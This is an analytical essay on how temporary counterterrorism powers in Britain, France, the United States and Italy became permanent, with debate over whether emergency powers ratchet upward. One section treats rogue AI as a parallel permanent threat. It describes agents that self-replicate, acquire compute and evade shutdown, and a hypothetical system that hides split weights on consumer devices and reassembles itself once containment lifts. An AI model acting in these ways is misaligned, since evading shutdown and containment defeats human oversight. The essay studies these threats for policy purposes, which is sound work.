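# Surveillance and civil-liberties costs of permanent threat management, from counterterrorism to rogue AI

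## What a permanent threat-management regime is

Permanent threat management means containing a danger indefinitely without expecting to end it. Governments treat many dangers this way. Since 2001 the most prominent has been terrorism, and the laws and agencies that states created to fight it reach far into private life. More recently, researchers have begun planning for AI systems that escape human control and spread from machine to machine, and some doubt that anyone could ever remove such systems completely.

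Public health has the clearest vocabulary for the difference between ending a threat and holding it at a tolerable level. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives definitions from a 1997 workshop. Control means reducing a disease to "a locally acceptable level" and continuing the measures that keep it there, as with diarrhoeal diseases. Elimination means reducing infections to zero in one region, as with measles or polio. The measures must continue even though nobody there is falling ill, because the infection could return. Eradication means reducing infections to zero everywhere, permanently, as with smallpox, after which the measures can stop.

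So a count of zero is not enough. Somebody also has to show that the threat cannot come back, and control offers no way to show that. A quiet year under control could mean that the measures are working or that the danger has gone. The direct way to find out is to stop the measures, which few officials would volunteer to do. The acceptable level of threat is also a judgement, and a government can lower it after any bad year.

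Control can still be a reasonable choice. Campaigns to eradicate malaria, yellow fever and yaws all failed, and Dowdle warns that failure can be enormously costly. The workshop's main conditions for attempting eradication were a tool that interrupts transmission, a test that finds every infection capable of spreading, and the absence of any reservoir outside human beings. Terrorism fits conditions like these poorly, because no test reveals who will take up violence and a new group can form without any link to an old one.

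### Three marks and three test cases

A permanent threat-management regime is a set of laws, agencies and routines that hold a threat down indefinitely, with no defined point at which the work is complete. It has three marks:

- It has no termination criterion. No law or policy names a condition that would end the work. A review date does not count, since it tells a parliament when to look and leaves open what finding would close the matter.
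- Officials exercise its powers continuously, on quiet days as well as after attacks.
- It includes bodies whose sole task is the threat, and which would have nothing to do if the threat vanished.

Two kinds of power recur in such regimes. An emergency power is an authority beyond the ordinary law that a government claims because of an exceptional danger and should give up when the danger ends. A standing surveillance power is a legal authority to collect or search data continuously, without having to justify each target separately. An order requiring a telephone company to hand over everybody's call records every day is a standing power, while a warrant to tap one suspect's phone is not. A power can be both kinds if a legislature grants it for a crisis and leaves it in force afterward.

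A war differs from a permanent threat-management regime because it has an opponent who can surrender or sign a treaty. A short emergency has a foreseeable end. Ordinary policing is closer, since nobody expects crime to stop. But a police officer normally needs grounds for suspecting a particular person before searching a house, and the same force deals with burglary, assault and fraud, so it would continue if any one of them disappeared.

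Counterterrorism has weakened these boundaries. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur*, Ní Aoláin (2018), then the UN's independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism, argued that the American "global war on terror" had dissolved some of the customary distinctions between war and peace. She wrote that when a legislature authorises force against terrorists abroad and keeps renewing the authority, the result is in effect a war without limits of time or place.

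Flood response falls outside the definition. Officials may close roads, order evacuations and requisition boats, but the emergency visibly ends when the water goes down. Ní Aoláin argues more generally that emergency powers are least likely to persist when legislators tailor them to a specific crisis, because its end is then obvious. Flood *defence*, by contrast, meets the definition in full, because an authority that maintains dikes and gauges works against a single threat all year and will never finish. Hardly anyone objects, since the work does not require surveillance of people.

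Tax enforcement is harder to classify. Evasion will never stop, and in many countries employers and banks send revenue officials data about people whom nobody suspects of anything, which is a standing surveillance power by the definition above. Tax enforcement still falls outside the category because a revenue agency exists to raise money and would have that job even if every taxpayer were honest. A separate anti-evasion agency would fall inside it, so the distinction is thin. More importantly, tax powers are ordinary law, and nobody promised to withdraw them once a crisis had passed. Ní Aoláin draws a similar line within counterterrorism. She treats rules on terrorist financing, which moved into an unregulated area after 2001, as ordinary law. She considers measures that cut directly and substantially into rights because of a terrorist threat to be a kind of emergency law that needs closer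 oversight. A permanent regime can therefore be unobjectionable, but it becomes a problem when it relies on powers that only an emergency could justify.

Counterterrorism after 2001 has all three marks. Emre Turkut's Verfassungsblog article *On 9/11 and three natures of a permanent state of emergency* (2022) quotes the legal theorist David Dyzenhaus, who thought the only new thing about the period after the attacks was how many people asserted that the emergency had "no foreseeable end" and was therefore permanent. According to Ní Aoláin, expansive counterterrorism law has become ordinary law in many states, so officials can use it at any time. Bodies devoted solely to counterterrorism exist at every level up to the UN Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee.

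### Civil liberties and the rule that emergencies end

Civil liberties here means five protections against the state. Privacy is a person's control over who sees their messages, movements and records. Freedom of speech and freedom of association protect what people say and whom they join. Due process lets anyone the state accuses or restricts learn the grounds and contest them before an independent judge. Freedom from arbitrary search requires officials to have a reason specific to a person or place before they look. A standing surveillance power weakens this last protection most, because it lets officials look without a specific reason.

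International human rights law lets governments restrict most of these liberties under certain conditions. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and its European and American counterparts, a state in grave crisis may *derogate*, or formally suspend some of its obligations. The Covenant requires that the crisis threaten the life of the nation and that the government have officially proclaimed an emergency. The European Commission of Human Rights said in a 1969 report on Greece that such a crisis must be actual or imminent, affect the whole nation, and threaten the organised life of the community, and that normal measures must be plainly inadequate.

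Every measure taken under a derogation must be necessary, proportionate and temporary. Proportionality is the legal test of whether a measure is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Courts apply the requirement of strict necessity to how long a measure lasts, how much territory it covers and what it regulates. States cannot suspend a few rights in any crisis, including freedom from torture and from slavery. Privacy, speech and association are not on the Covenant's list of such rights, so their protection during a derogation depends entirely on the conditions above.

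A permanent regime fails the requirement that emergency powers be temporary. Ní Aoláin writes that international law does not allow the permanent use of emergency powers, and she counts routine renewal over years or decades as permanent use. (By the time she wrote, the UN's Human Rights Committee had dealt with a 21-year emergency in Egypt and a 38-year one in Syria.) She argues that the longer an emergency lasts, the more a government should have to justify and the less a court should defer to it. This argument rests on the idea that an emergency power should help defeat the crisis that called for it, and so end the need for the power. Decades of use would then suggest that the power is failing. That inference is sound for a crisis that a state can defeat, but if the state can only contain the threat, decades of use could also mean that the power is working, so the rule gives less guidance.

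Governments can lawfully avoid the time limit because the treaties separately permit *limitations*, narrower restrictions for purposes such as public safety. Limitations must be necessary, minimally intrusive, proportionate and non-discriminatory, but they need no proclaimed emergency or end date. Much of Ní Aoláin's report concerns governments that use ordinary law to pass powers as broad as emergency powers. She calls the result a de facto emergency. In her account, a legislature may pass a temporary emergency act and later put the same powers into an ordinary statute, without the word "emergency" in the title. It may also write exceptional powers into ordinary law from the start, or give ministers reserve powers that they can activate without a proclamation. She calls it a "complex emergency" when measures accumulate until their combined effect is hard to see. Governments acting in these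 ways seldom notify other states, as a derogation would require, so the treaty bodies that monitor human rights often know little about the consequences.

Her report is not binding on states. She cites decades of data linking long emergencies to serious human rights violations and calls the connection indisputable, but the connection alone doesn't show that the emergencies cause the violations. Governments that keep emergencies going for decades are often ones that already face violence, or were already inclined to abuse their opponents. Her observation that emergency powers spread to other uses is easier to check case by case. Some countries, for example, set up special courts for terrorist suspects and later used them to try other kinds of defendants.

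### Rogue AI as a threat without an end

Rogue AI means an AI system running outside the control of any responsible person, possibly copying itself between machines. The broader term is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a stricter definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), counting only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an AI agent that learns to copy itself, obtain compute (the chips and data centres on which AI systems run) and evade shutdown. Such replication bears most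 on permanence, because the copies outlive the original agent's task and no authority can enforce a shutdown on every machine they might occupy. A company might not even notice, believing it had decommissioned agents that were still running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) also describes a spreading population with "no single off switch", but notes that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations.

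States might be able only to suppress such a population because hidden copies could outlast containment. Gruetzemacher separates containing a rogue system, by cutting off data centres, networks or power, from neutralising it. If officials lift the containment too early, the danger returns at close to its old size. A hostile system could prepare for that moment by splitting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many consumer devices and leaving behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model once restrictions ease. The only sure remedy he names is leaving some or all of the containment in place indefinitely, though he also thinks that replacing the network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence. He doubts that governments would go that far unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. Reid and colleagues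 point out that a single example can prove a hidden capability exists, but ruling one out requires exhaustive testing against an adversary who is trying to avoid the test. The same holds for hidden copies, so a clean scan would not prove that none remain. Still, the dormant copy is hypothetical, and Gruetzemacher suspects that running a model scattered in this way might take too much computation. Where control fails by accident, he adds, disabling whatever mechanism coordinated the systems may be enough. Dowdle's point that better tools can make an ineradicable disease eradicable also applies here.

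Officials who have rehearsed such a crisis asked for familiar kinds of powers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises at RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the second half of each exercise, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through digital systems worldwide. Many thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. They wanted a plan and the means to identify, track and shut down compromised systems. In two of the exercises, the discussion of building shutdown switches into networked products raised concerns about civil rights. The exercises indicate what people in those posts would ask for, but not how likely such a crisis is, because the scenario assumed that the agents were spreading.

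Copies of a rogue AI system would sit on machines that people own and use for everything else, so searching for them would also mean searching people's computers and traffic. A permanent apparatus for suppressing rogue AI, with authority over compute and networks, might acquire powers like those that open-ended counterterrorism produced, and these might be hard to remove even after the reason for them had weakened. Nobody has run such an apparatus long enough to show whether this would happen or whether the protection would justify that risk. Britain, France, Italy and the United States have run counterterrorism regimes for decades, so the evidence has to start there.

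## How temporary powers became permanent

Most of the powers in this history originally had an end date. In 1974 British ministers asked Parliament for powers lasting six months. France's 2015 state of emergency could last only twelve days without a vote by lawmakers. Italy's parliament approved a new prison regime for three years, and under American law a national emergency ends after one year unless the president renews it. The powers outlasted those dates, in some cases by decades, though the legal steps used to extend them differed from country to country.

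### Northern Ireland and Britain: renewal, then re-enactment

Northern Ireland's parliament passed the Civil Authorities (Special Powers) Act in April 1922, during the violence that followed the partition of Ireland. The Act let the minister of home affairs issue almost any regulation he thought necessary to keep order. Police could search homes without a warrant, and the government could intern people without trial. The Act was due to expire after one year, but parliament renewed it annually until 1928, then extended it for five years, and in 1933 removed the expiry date.

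The Act was meant to restore order, but the worst of the violence had ended well before 1933. By then the government was arguing that the Act kept the peace, and a year without violence could not disprove that. The Act was still in force in 1972, when London took over the government of Northern Ireland and the parliament that had passed the Act stopped sitting. Westminster repealed it a year later and replaced it with another temporary law, the Northern Ireland (Emergency Provisions) Act 1973.

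Britain had a second temporary regime by the following year. In *The Normalisation of Emergency Powers*, Ní Cheallacháin traces it to the Birmingham bombings of November 1974, in which the Provisional IRA killed 21 people. Within days the government introduced the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, and Parliament passed it in a single sitting. Roy Jenkins, the home secretary, called his own bill "draconian". The Act let police hold terrorist suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers ban organisations and exclude people from Great Britain.

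When the Act first came up for renewal, in May 1975, the IRA was observing a ceasefire. Ministers argued that the threat of further violence remained, and the IRA did resume its campaign in January 1976. Parliament passed a new version of the Act that year. Later renewals are harder to justify in the same way, because deaths in the conflict had dropped significantly by 1977 and never returned to the level of the early 1970s. Parliament still kept renewing the Act, and passed further versions in 1984 and 1989.

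For her doctorate, Ní Cheallacháin studied how MPs argued in 85 House of Commons debates on counterterrorism between 1973 and 2019. She found that they never agreed on what the temporary powers were for. Some wanted to eradicate political violence in Great Britain, some wanted to reduce it to a manageable level, and others mainly wanted an exceptional law to condemn terrorism. So they also disagreed about what the evidence meant. When violence fell, supporters of renewal concluded that the powers were working and still needed, while opponents concluded from the same figures that the powers had served their purpose.

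Both readings fitted the figures, so the outcome depended on who had to prove their case, and governments put that burden on the opponents. The Conservative MP Tom King gave the political reason, saying that no government could ignore how "ferocious" the criticism would be if it seemed to have left people exposed.

Most MPs also stopped paying attention. The main debate on the 1974 bill lasted six hours and had 42 speeches, whereas the renewal debates lasted two hours at most and averaged 13 speeches. Of the 667 MPs who spoke in the debates Ní Cheallacháin examined, about half spoke in only one, usually just after an attack, and only 136 spoke in four or more. A small group turned up year after year to oppose the powers on principle.

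Most MPs agreed that some exceptional powers should continue, so critics concentrated on improving reviews and appeals. Ní Cheallacháin thinks this helped embed the powers, because better procedures made them look less exceptional. Her main example is Lord Jellicoe's official review of 1983. The 1974 Act covered only terrorism connected with Northern Ireland. Jellicoe thought it made "little sense" to have special measures against terrorism from only one source, and he worried that the law looked anti-Irish. He recommended extending the powers to international terrorism, which Parliament did in 1984. As Ní Cheallacháin points out, nobody had shown that international terrorism threatened the life of the nation.

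The extension mattered once peace came, because Jenkins had justified the Act by the threat from the Provisional IRA. That threat had largely receded by the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, although a splinter group killed 29 people at Omagh four months later. But a 1996 review by the judge Lord Lloyd had already concluded that Britain would need permanent legislation even after a lasting peace in Northern Ireland, because of terrorism from elsewhere. Labour had introduced the 1974 Act and then, in opposition, had voted for years against renewing it. In 2000 a Labour government replaced it with the permanent Terrorism Act.

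The new Act kept the bans on organisations and the seven-day detention, although a judge now had to approve any long detention. Some other powers had already ended in 1998, when ministers let the exclusion orders lapse and Parliament abolished internment.

### France: copying the emergency into ordinary law

President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on 14 November 2015, the day after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. He used a 1955 law from the Algerian War. The law requires parliament to approve any emergency longer than twelve days, and the National Assembly approved a three-month extension by 551 votes to 6. Under the emergency, prefects, who represent the central government locally, could order searches without a judge's warrant, and the interior minister could place people under house arrest.

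On 14 July 2016, Hollande announced that the emergency would expire later that month, since a law passed in June had strengthened ordinary police powers. That night a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency by another six months. The Nation's *Even as ISIL Fades, States of Emergency Are Becoming Permanent*, written in 2017, counts six renewals, the last under Emmanuel Macron.

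Macron had a different way out. His government argued that the terrorist threat had become lasting, so that France could not stay in an emergency forever but also could not do without some of the emergency's tools. Its answer was a law "strengthening internal security and the fight against terrorism", which the French call SILT after its initials. The Assembly passed the bill at first reading by 415 votes to 127 on 3 October 2017, the Senate approved the final text on 18 October, and the emergency ended on 1 November. The law carried over four of the emergency measures under new names:

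| Under the emergency | Under the SILT law | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| House arrest | Individual measure of administrative control and surveillance | The minister can confine a person to a municipality, but no longer to a home, and for 12 months at most |
| Administrative search | Visit and seizure | A judge in Paris must authorise it beforehand |
| Protection or security zone | Protection perimeter | Officers check people entering a place or event at risk of terrorism |
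| Closure of meeting places | Closure of places of worship | Closure lasts six months at most and requires a link to the promotion of terrorism |

Parliament dropped curfews and the emergency's broad powers over public gatherings. It also added a sunset clause, under which the four measures would expire on 31 December 2020 unless parliament renewed them. In December 2020 parliament extended them to 31 July 2021, partly because the Covid-19 epidemic had left little time for a full debate. A law of 30 July 2021 made them permanent. The government had presented the bill in April, a few days after a man stabbed a police employee to death at Rambouillet.

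The SILT law restricted civil liberties more than the law before November 2015 had, but less than the state of emergency. It gave officials several ways of restricting people whom no court had convicted of anything. The Ligue des droits de l'homme, a French human rights organisation, said that it would "trample individual and shared liberties", according to historians at Utrecht University in the USHS Blog's *The State of Emergency, Part 2*. But the powers were narrower than those used during the emergency, and judges had a larger part in them, so the government could present a permanent law as a return to normality.

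Nobody had defined the condition for ending the emergency, so strictly speaking it was never met. The Utrecht historians ask when a government facing unpredictable attacks could guarantee that an emergency was no longer necessary. The Nation's opinion piece noted that the Islamic State group had just lost Mosul, the largest city it held. But the attack in Nice had shown that a single attacker needed no territory.

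Ní Aoláin criticises this practice, and France is not unusual in following it. Turkut's Verfassungsblog article names Israel and Turkey as countries with large bodies of antiterrorism law that began as temporary measures.

### The United States: renewal by signature

An American president can renew a national emergency without anyone's approval, which is roughly what Congress had hoped to prevent. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found four outdated emergencies still in effect, including the bank emergency Franklin Roosevelt had declared in 1933 (Little, History.com). The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and put a time limit on later ones. An emergency now ends on its anniversary unless, within the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress (Trump, 2025).

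Congress could originally end an emergency by passing a resolution that did not need the president's signature (Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* that such resolutions were unconstitutional. Since then, Congress has needed a two-thirds majority to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. The National Emergencies Act also requires each chamber to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, but neither held such a vote until 2019.

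George W. Bush declared a national emergency on 14 September 2001, exactly 25 years after the National Emergencies Act became law. His proclamation gave him wider authority to call up reservists and the National Guard. Nine days later he declared a second emergency, which lets the State Department and the Treasury designate people and groups as terrorists and impose sanctions on them. Every president since has renewed both. In September 2026 Donald Trump renewed the first for the 25th year in a row (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

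Trump's stated reason for renewing the emergency was that "the terrorist threat continues". His notice from the year before, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), uses the same words. That statement has been true every year since 2001. The notice does not specify any event or finding that would make the emergency unnecessary, and the National Emergencies Act does not require one.

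Other emergencies have lasted even longer on similar reasoning. On 3 November 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared during the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) gives the reason that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized". A separate emergency over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House issued the renewal notice late, according to *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a table kept by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. In 2014 Barack Obama cancelled the main provisions of an emergency concerning Iraq but left the emergency in place. Trump renewed it in May 2026, and other orders issued under it may still depend on it.

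*National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported 30 national emergencies in effect in February 2019, and *The Government Shutdown Isn't Stopping Trump From Amassing 'Emergency' Powers* (Reason, 2025) put the number at roughly 50 in mid-2025. Trump has declared more since, including one over the electricity grid in August 2026 (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). Presidents also sometimes cancel emergencies, so the number in effect in late 2026 is probably still around 50.

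That figure overstates the harm to Americans' liberties, since most of these emergencies exist to impose sanctions on foreigners. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) finds surprisingly little abuse of emergency powers before 2019, apart from the sanctions law. Until then, presidents had declared only five emergencies outside that law, all in response to sudden events such as the September 2001 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. She dates the change to 2019, when Trump declared an emergency to get money for a border wall that Congress had not funded.

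Michael McConnell, a former federal judge, points out in City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five* that Congress, not the 2001 emergency, gave Bush the surveillance powers for which the period became known. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act by overwhelming majorities. Several of the act's surveillance provisions had sunset clauses, and Congress repeatedly extended them, as it did Section 702, a later law on collecting foreigners' communications. The main American surveillance powers therefore lasted through votes, much as Britain's did, while the presidential emergency continued without any.

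### Italy: a prison regime for the Mafia

Italy took ten years to make a temporary power against organised crime permanent. On 23 May 1992 the Sicilian Mafia blew up a motorway near Palermo, killing Giovanni Falcone, the country's best-known anti-Mafia magistrate, along with his wife and three police officers. On 8 June the government issued a decree expanding article 41-bis of the prison law so that the justice minister could suspend the normal prison rules for individual members of the Mafia and similar organisations. Parliament confirmed the decree on 7 August, less than three weeks after a second bomb killed Falcone's colleague Paolo Borsellino.

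Italy's 41-bis prison regime was meant to stop mafia bosses from running their organisations from prison. Prisoners held under it rarely see their relatives, and usually only through glass. Staff monitor the visits and read the mail.

Parliament first approved the measure for three years, then extended it to the end of 1999, 2000 and 2002 in turn. A law of 23 December 2002 made it permanent and added terrorism to the offences it covers. Earlier that year a revived Red Brigades group had murdered Marco Biagi, an adviser to the labour ministry.

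The Mafia's bombing campaign against the state had ended, with no comparable attacks after 1993. But the case for 41-bis rested on communication between prisoners and organisations that still existed, and on those terms the danger remained. This argument was more specific than the ones British and American leaders used, because officials could in principle test it for each prisoner. Supporters could also cite complaints from the bosses themselves, such as the protest against 41-bis that Leoluca Bagarella, a convicted Mafia leader, read out at a court hearing in July 2002.

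However, the test favoured renewal. Under the 2002 law, each order lasted one or two years, and the minister could then renew it a year at a time unless it emerged that the prisoner had lost the *ability* to contact the organisation. Ten years without sending a message did not show this, because the regime exists to prevent messages. The law no longer had an expiry date, and a prisoner had no obvious way to earn release from the regime.

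### What the four routes share

In each country the law set a date for ending the power, but no test for deciding whether to end it. When the date came, lawmakers or presidents asked whether the threat still existed. With terrorism or organised crime the answer was always going to be yes. They could have asked whether the threat was still too great for ordinary law, which is closer to what international law requires, but that question is harder to answer and a wrong answer could lead to deaths.

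King's remark about ferocious criticism probably applies outside Britain too. A leader who lets a power lapse shortly before an attack can expect personal blame. The harm from renewal falls mostly on people who are few in number, unpopular or unaware that the power affects them.

Three of the countries also widened their description of the threat. Britain extended it from Irish to international terrorism, Italy from the Mafia to terrorists, and American presidents from the attacks of one day to terrorism in general. Each change made it less likely that the threat would ever end. In the three European countries, lawmakers added safeguards as the powers became permanent. The safeguards were worth having, but they also made it easier to vote for permanence.

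Gross (2020) concludes in *Emergency's Challenges* that sunset clauses and renewal requirements now do little to stop exceptional powers from becoming normal. This describes the American notices well, but it fits France less well. The end of the French emergency and the later expiry dates made parliament decide which powers to keep, and the number of votes against rose from 6 in November 2015 to 127 in October 2017.

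In all four of these cases, a power became permanent, so they also cannot show how often that happens. The Brennan Center's table gives some idea for the United States. Of the first 65 national emergencies, declared between November 1979 and May 2020, about 30 were still in force in June 2026. Presidents or Congress ended most of the others, although in several cases a new declaration addressed the same issue. Congress has ended one, the Covid-19 emergency, by a joint resolution in April 2023.

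## Whether emergency powers only ever grow

More than half of the first 65 American emergencies have ended, so exceptional powers do not always last. Many writers nonetheless believe that emergencies expand the state in a way that nobody ever fully reverses. They call this the ratchet, after the tool that turns in only one direction. The argument has five steps:

1. An emergency raises the power of the state above its earlier level.
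2. When the emergency ends, part of the increase survives.
3. The raised level becomes the starting point for the next emergency.
4. Emergencies keep happening.
5. So the power of the state climbs over time.

The argument also assumes that the powers that outlast one emergency do not shrink before the next. Its supporters seldom defend that assumption, and several of the cases below count against it.

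### Why power might rise more easily than it falls

The American economist Robert Higgs made the argument well known in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how wars and depressions enlarged the US government. His shorter restatement, *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), divides each episode into five phases: normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normality. Higgs accepts that during retrenchment governments give up some of what they gained, but he claims they still end up larger than if they had kept growing at the old rate. This is hard to test because nobody can observe how a government would have grown without the crisis.

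Oren Gross applied similar reasoning to counterterrorism in *Chaos and Rules* (2003). His most detailed example is the right to silence. In 1988 the British government restricted that right in Northern Ireland, arguing that terrorists were refusing to answer police questions. But the new rules covered every suspect, including those with no link to terrorism. In 1994 Parliament enacted nearly identical rules for England and Wales. Objections were much louder this time, but many objectors had not complained in 1988. Gross thinks six years of debate had accustomed the public to the idea.

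One explanation for the ratchet is that people's expectations change. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s thought about the military draft much as they thought about drunk drivers, as one of the bad things that sometimes happen. He also points to organisations that find new work when the crisis ends. The War Finance Corporation, which steered capital to American industry during the First World War, went on to finance farm exports. Court decisions made during the crisis also remain as precedents.

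Another explanation is the fear of blame that Tom King described in the British renewal debates. In *The NSA Surveillance Controversy* (Harvard National Security Journal, 2013), Austen Givens argues that sunset clauses help because letting a power lapse takes almost no political effort. King's remark suggests that Givens is too optimistic, since ministers also feared blame for a lapse.

Blame seems the best of these explanations for counterterrorism, where the threat never clearly ends. It works only while voters still fear the threat, so it doesn't explain well what happens once a war is clearly over.

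### The case against the ratchet

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think the ratchet theory is mostly wrong. *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) defends American judges' habit of deferring to the president in emergencies, and the ratchet was one of the main arguments against that habit. Posner and Vermeule object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets emergency powers grow but stops them from shrinking. A legislature that can pass a law can also repeal it. They add that the theory makes implausible assumptions about people's rationality, because people who expected emergency powers to stick could allow for that before agreeing to them.

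Fear of blame is part of the answer, since knowing about the risk of blame in advance doesn't remove it. Foresight also helps little when the harm falls on other people. In 2001 Britain gave its home secretary the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely. The power did not apply to British citizens, so most voters had no personal reason to ask how long it would last.

Posner and Vermeule also accuse ratchet theorists of being selective about history. American presidents have become more powerful, but Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain this better than emergencies do. The theory also leaves out the expansion of individual rights. Reversals are easy to find. The Sedition Act of 1918 made it a crime to use abusive language about the government in wartime, and Congress repealed it within three years. In 1988 Congress apologised to Japanese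 Americans interned during the Second World War and paid them compensation. This objection refutes the claim that emergency powers never shrink, but it is weaker against Gross, who can show that the 1994 rules on silence copied those of 1988.

Some scholars have drawn the opposite lesson from the same history, that the public comes to regret the excesses of each emergency and enters the next one with stronger rights. Posner and Vermeule call this the libertarian ratchet, and they reject it too. But it fits some of the evidence. In 1942 the US government interned more than 100,000 people of Japanese descent. After September 2001 it detained more than a thousand people, mostly foreigners and often on minor immigration charges, but it attempted nothing like the internment of 1942. Over the same decades, its capacity to monitor communications grew enormously. Some state powers can therefore shrink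 while others grow.

Finally, a lasting change may be a sensible one. The September 2001 attacks showed that hijackers might be willing to die and able to fly the plane, neither of which airline security had allowed for. Stronger cockpit doors still made sense after the shock had passed. Posner and Vermeule write that ratchets prevent a return to the old arrangements, but that sometimes those arrangements ought to change. This seems right, and it means that a power's survival does not by itself show entrenchment. The reason for the power must also have weakened. Someone has to check whether it has, which the British and American renewal laws did not seriously require.

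### Opportunity rather than panic

Mark Tushnet, another American law professor, agrees in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004) that the evidence for ratchets is weak. But he thinks emergencies are dangerous because they weaken the opposition that normally restrains officials who want more control over the public even in quiet times. Those officials are then likely to exaggerate the threat to keep their support. Higgs similarly describes the Patriot Act as mostly a collection of provisions that the Justice Department had wanted for years. If officials behave this way, they will have little interest in giving up a power when the danger passes, because the danger was not their main reason for wanting it.

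Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, replied that emergencies do widen what is politically possible, but often for the better. The American Civil War led to the end of slavery, the Depression produced social security, and American women gained the vote after the First World War. They see no reason to think politicians are more cynical in emergencies than at other times.

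The list is a useful corrective, but the changes on it have lasted for generations, and Posner and Vermeule credit emergencies with bringing them about. They therefore seem to agree with Higgs that emergencies can change a state permanently. On the Depression, at least, they differ from him mainly in welcoming the result.

Posner and Vermeule extended their defence of judicial deference in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). David Cole, a law professor who has also litigated civil liberties cases, argued in his review, *No Reason to Believe* (2008), that history justifies more suspicion of governments in emergencies than Posner and Vermeule allow. The wartime prosecutions of dissenters, the internment of Japanese Americans and the anti-communist purges of the 1950s are now widely regarded as mistakes, and their victims were mostly foreigners, minorities or people with unpopular opinions. Cole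 also thought that courts do restrain governments, partly because a ruling made after one crisis can bind officials in the next.

Cole's argument is a good reason to want judges involved, but it doesn't support the claim that emergency powers only ever grow. If rulings can restrain later governments, precedent can reduce the powers a government starts with in the next emergency as well as expand them.

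### What governments asked for and what they got

Even right after an attack, governments do not simply get what they want. Vermeule (2008), in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7*, examines two American laws from 2001 and the British Terrorism Act 2006, which followed the London bombings of 7 July 2005. In all three cases the government received substantially less than it had requested:

| What the government wanted | What the legislature passed |
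|---|---|
| Military force to pre-empt any future "terrorism or aggression" against the United States | Force against those responsible for the September 2001 attacks and those who harboured them |
| Indefinite detention of foreigners on security grounds, without judicial review | Detention for seven days, with judicial review |
| Detention of terrorist suspects in Britain for 90 days without charge | Detention for 28 days |

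Vermeule argues that urgency weakens whichever side needs a deal more, which is often the government. When the White House objected to the sunset clauses in the Patriot Act, Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked whether President Bush would veto the bill over them, and the president's negotiator had to say no. The effect of fear is also unpredictable, because an attack makes some people more afraid of terrorists and others more afraid of the government. Tony Blair lost the vote on 90-day detention because 49 of his own MPs rebelled.

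The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Vermeule compares the laws with what governments asked for, whereas civil libertarians usually compare them with the law before the attack. Compared with the earlier law, all three laws added power, and even after Blair's defeat the detention limit doubled from 14 days to 28. Vermeule accepts that governments usually gain power after an attack, but denies that they systematically gain more than a rational legislature would give them.

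His article is mainly about how governments gain powers, so it offers little evidence on whether they keep them. The later history of his examples is mixed. Congress made most of the expiring Patriot Act powers permanent in 2006, and successive presidents stretched the 2001 authorisation of force to cover groups that had not existed when Congress passed it. But Britain's 28-day limit depended on an annual order, which a new government let lapse in January 2011. The limit went back to 14 days, still twice what it had been in 2000.

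### Section 44: a power that shrank

Police made heavy use of the broad stop-and-search power in section 44 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, then lost almost all of it. A senior officer could authorise searches across a chosen area for up to 28 days, and any uniformed constable there could then stop and search people without suspecting them of anything. The home secretary had to confirm any authorisation lasting more than 48 hours, but there was no limit on renewals. From February 2001, police in London continuously renewed an authorisation covering the Metropolitan Police's whole territory. The public learned of this only through a court case.

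The case began in September 2003 outside an arms fair in London's Docklands. Police stopped Kevin Gillan, a student on his way to protest, and took his printouts about the demonstration. Later that day they stopped Pennie Quinton, a journalist who had come to film the protest. According to EachOther's *Stop, Search, Repeat*, the police found nothing incriminating on her, but she felt too intimidated to go back. Both sued and lost in the British courts, including the House of Lords.

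Meanwhile, police were using the power more. They made 33,177 searches under section 44 in 2004/5, 44,545 in 2005/6, about 37,000 in 2006/7 and 117,278 in 2007/8, according to figures from the later judgment reproduced in Privacy International's *European Court rules against UK anti-terrorism stop and search powers*. The jump in 2007/8 followed failed car bombings in London and an attack on Glasgow airport. In 2008/9, the total passed 200,000.

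Lord Carlile, the independent reviewer of Britain's terrorism laws, noted in his report on 2007 that some section 44 searches had led to arrests for other crimes, but none had ever led to an arrest for a terrorism offence. In 2009/10 police made about 101,000 of these searches and about 500 arrests, again none for terrorism. Supporters could reply that random searches deter attackers, who cannot know where the police will be. The arrest figures neither support nor rule out that effect.

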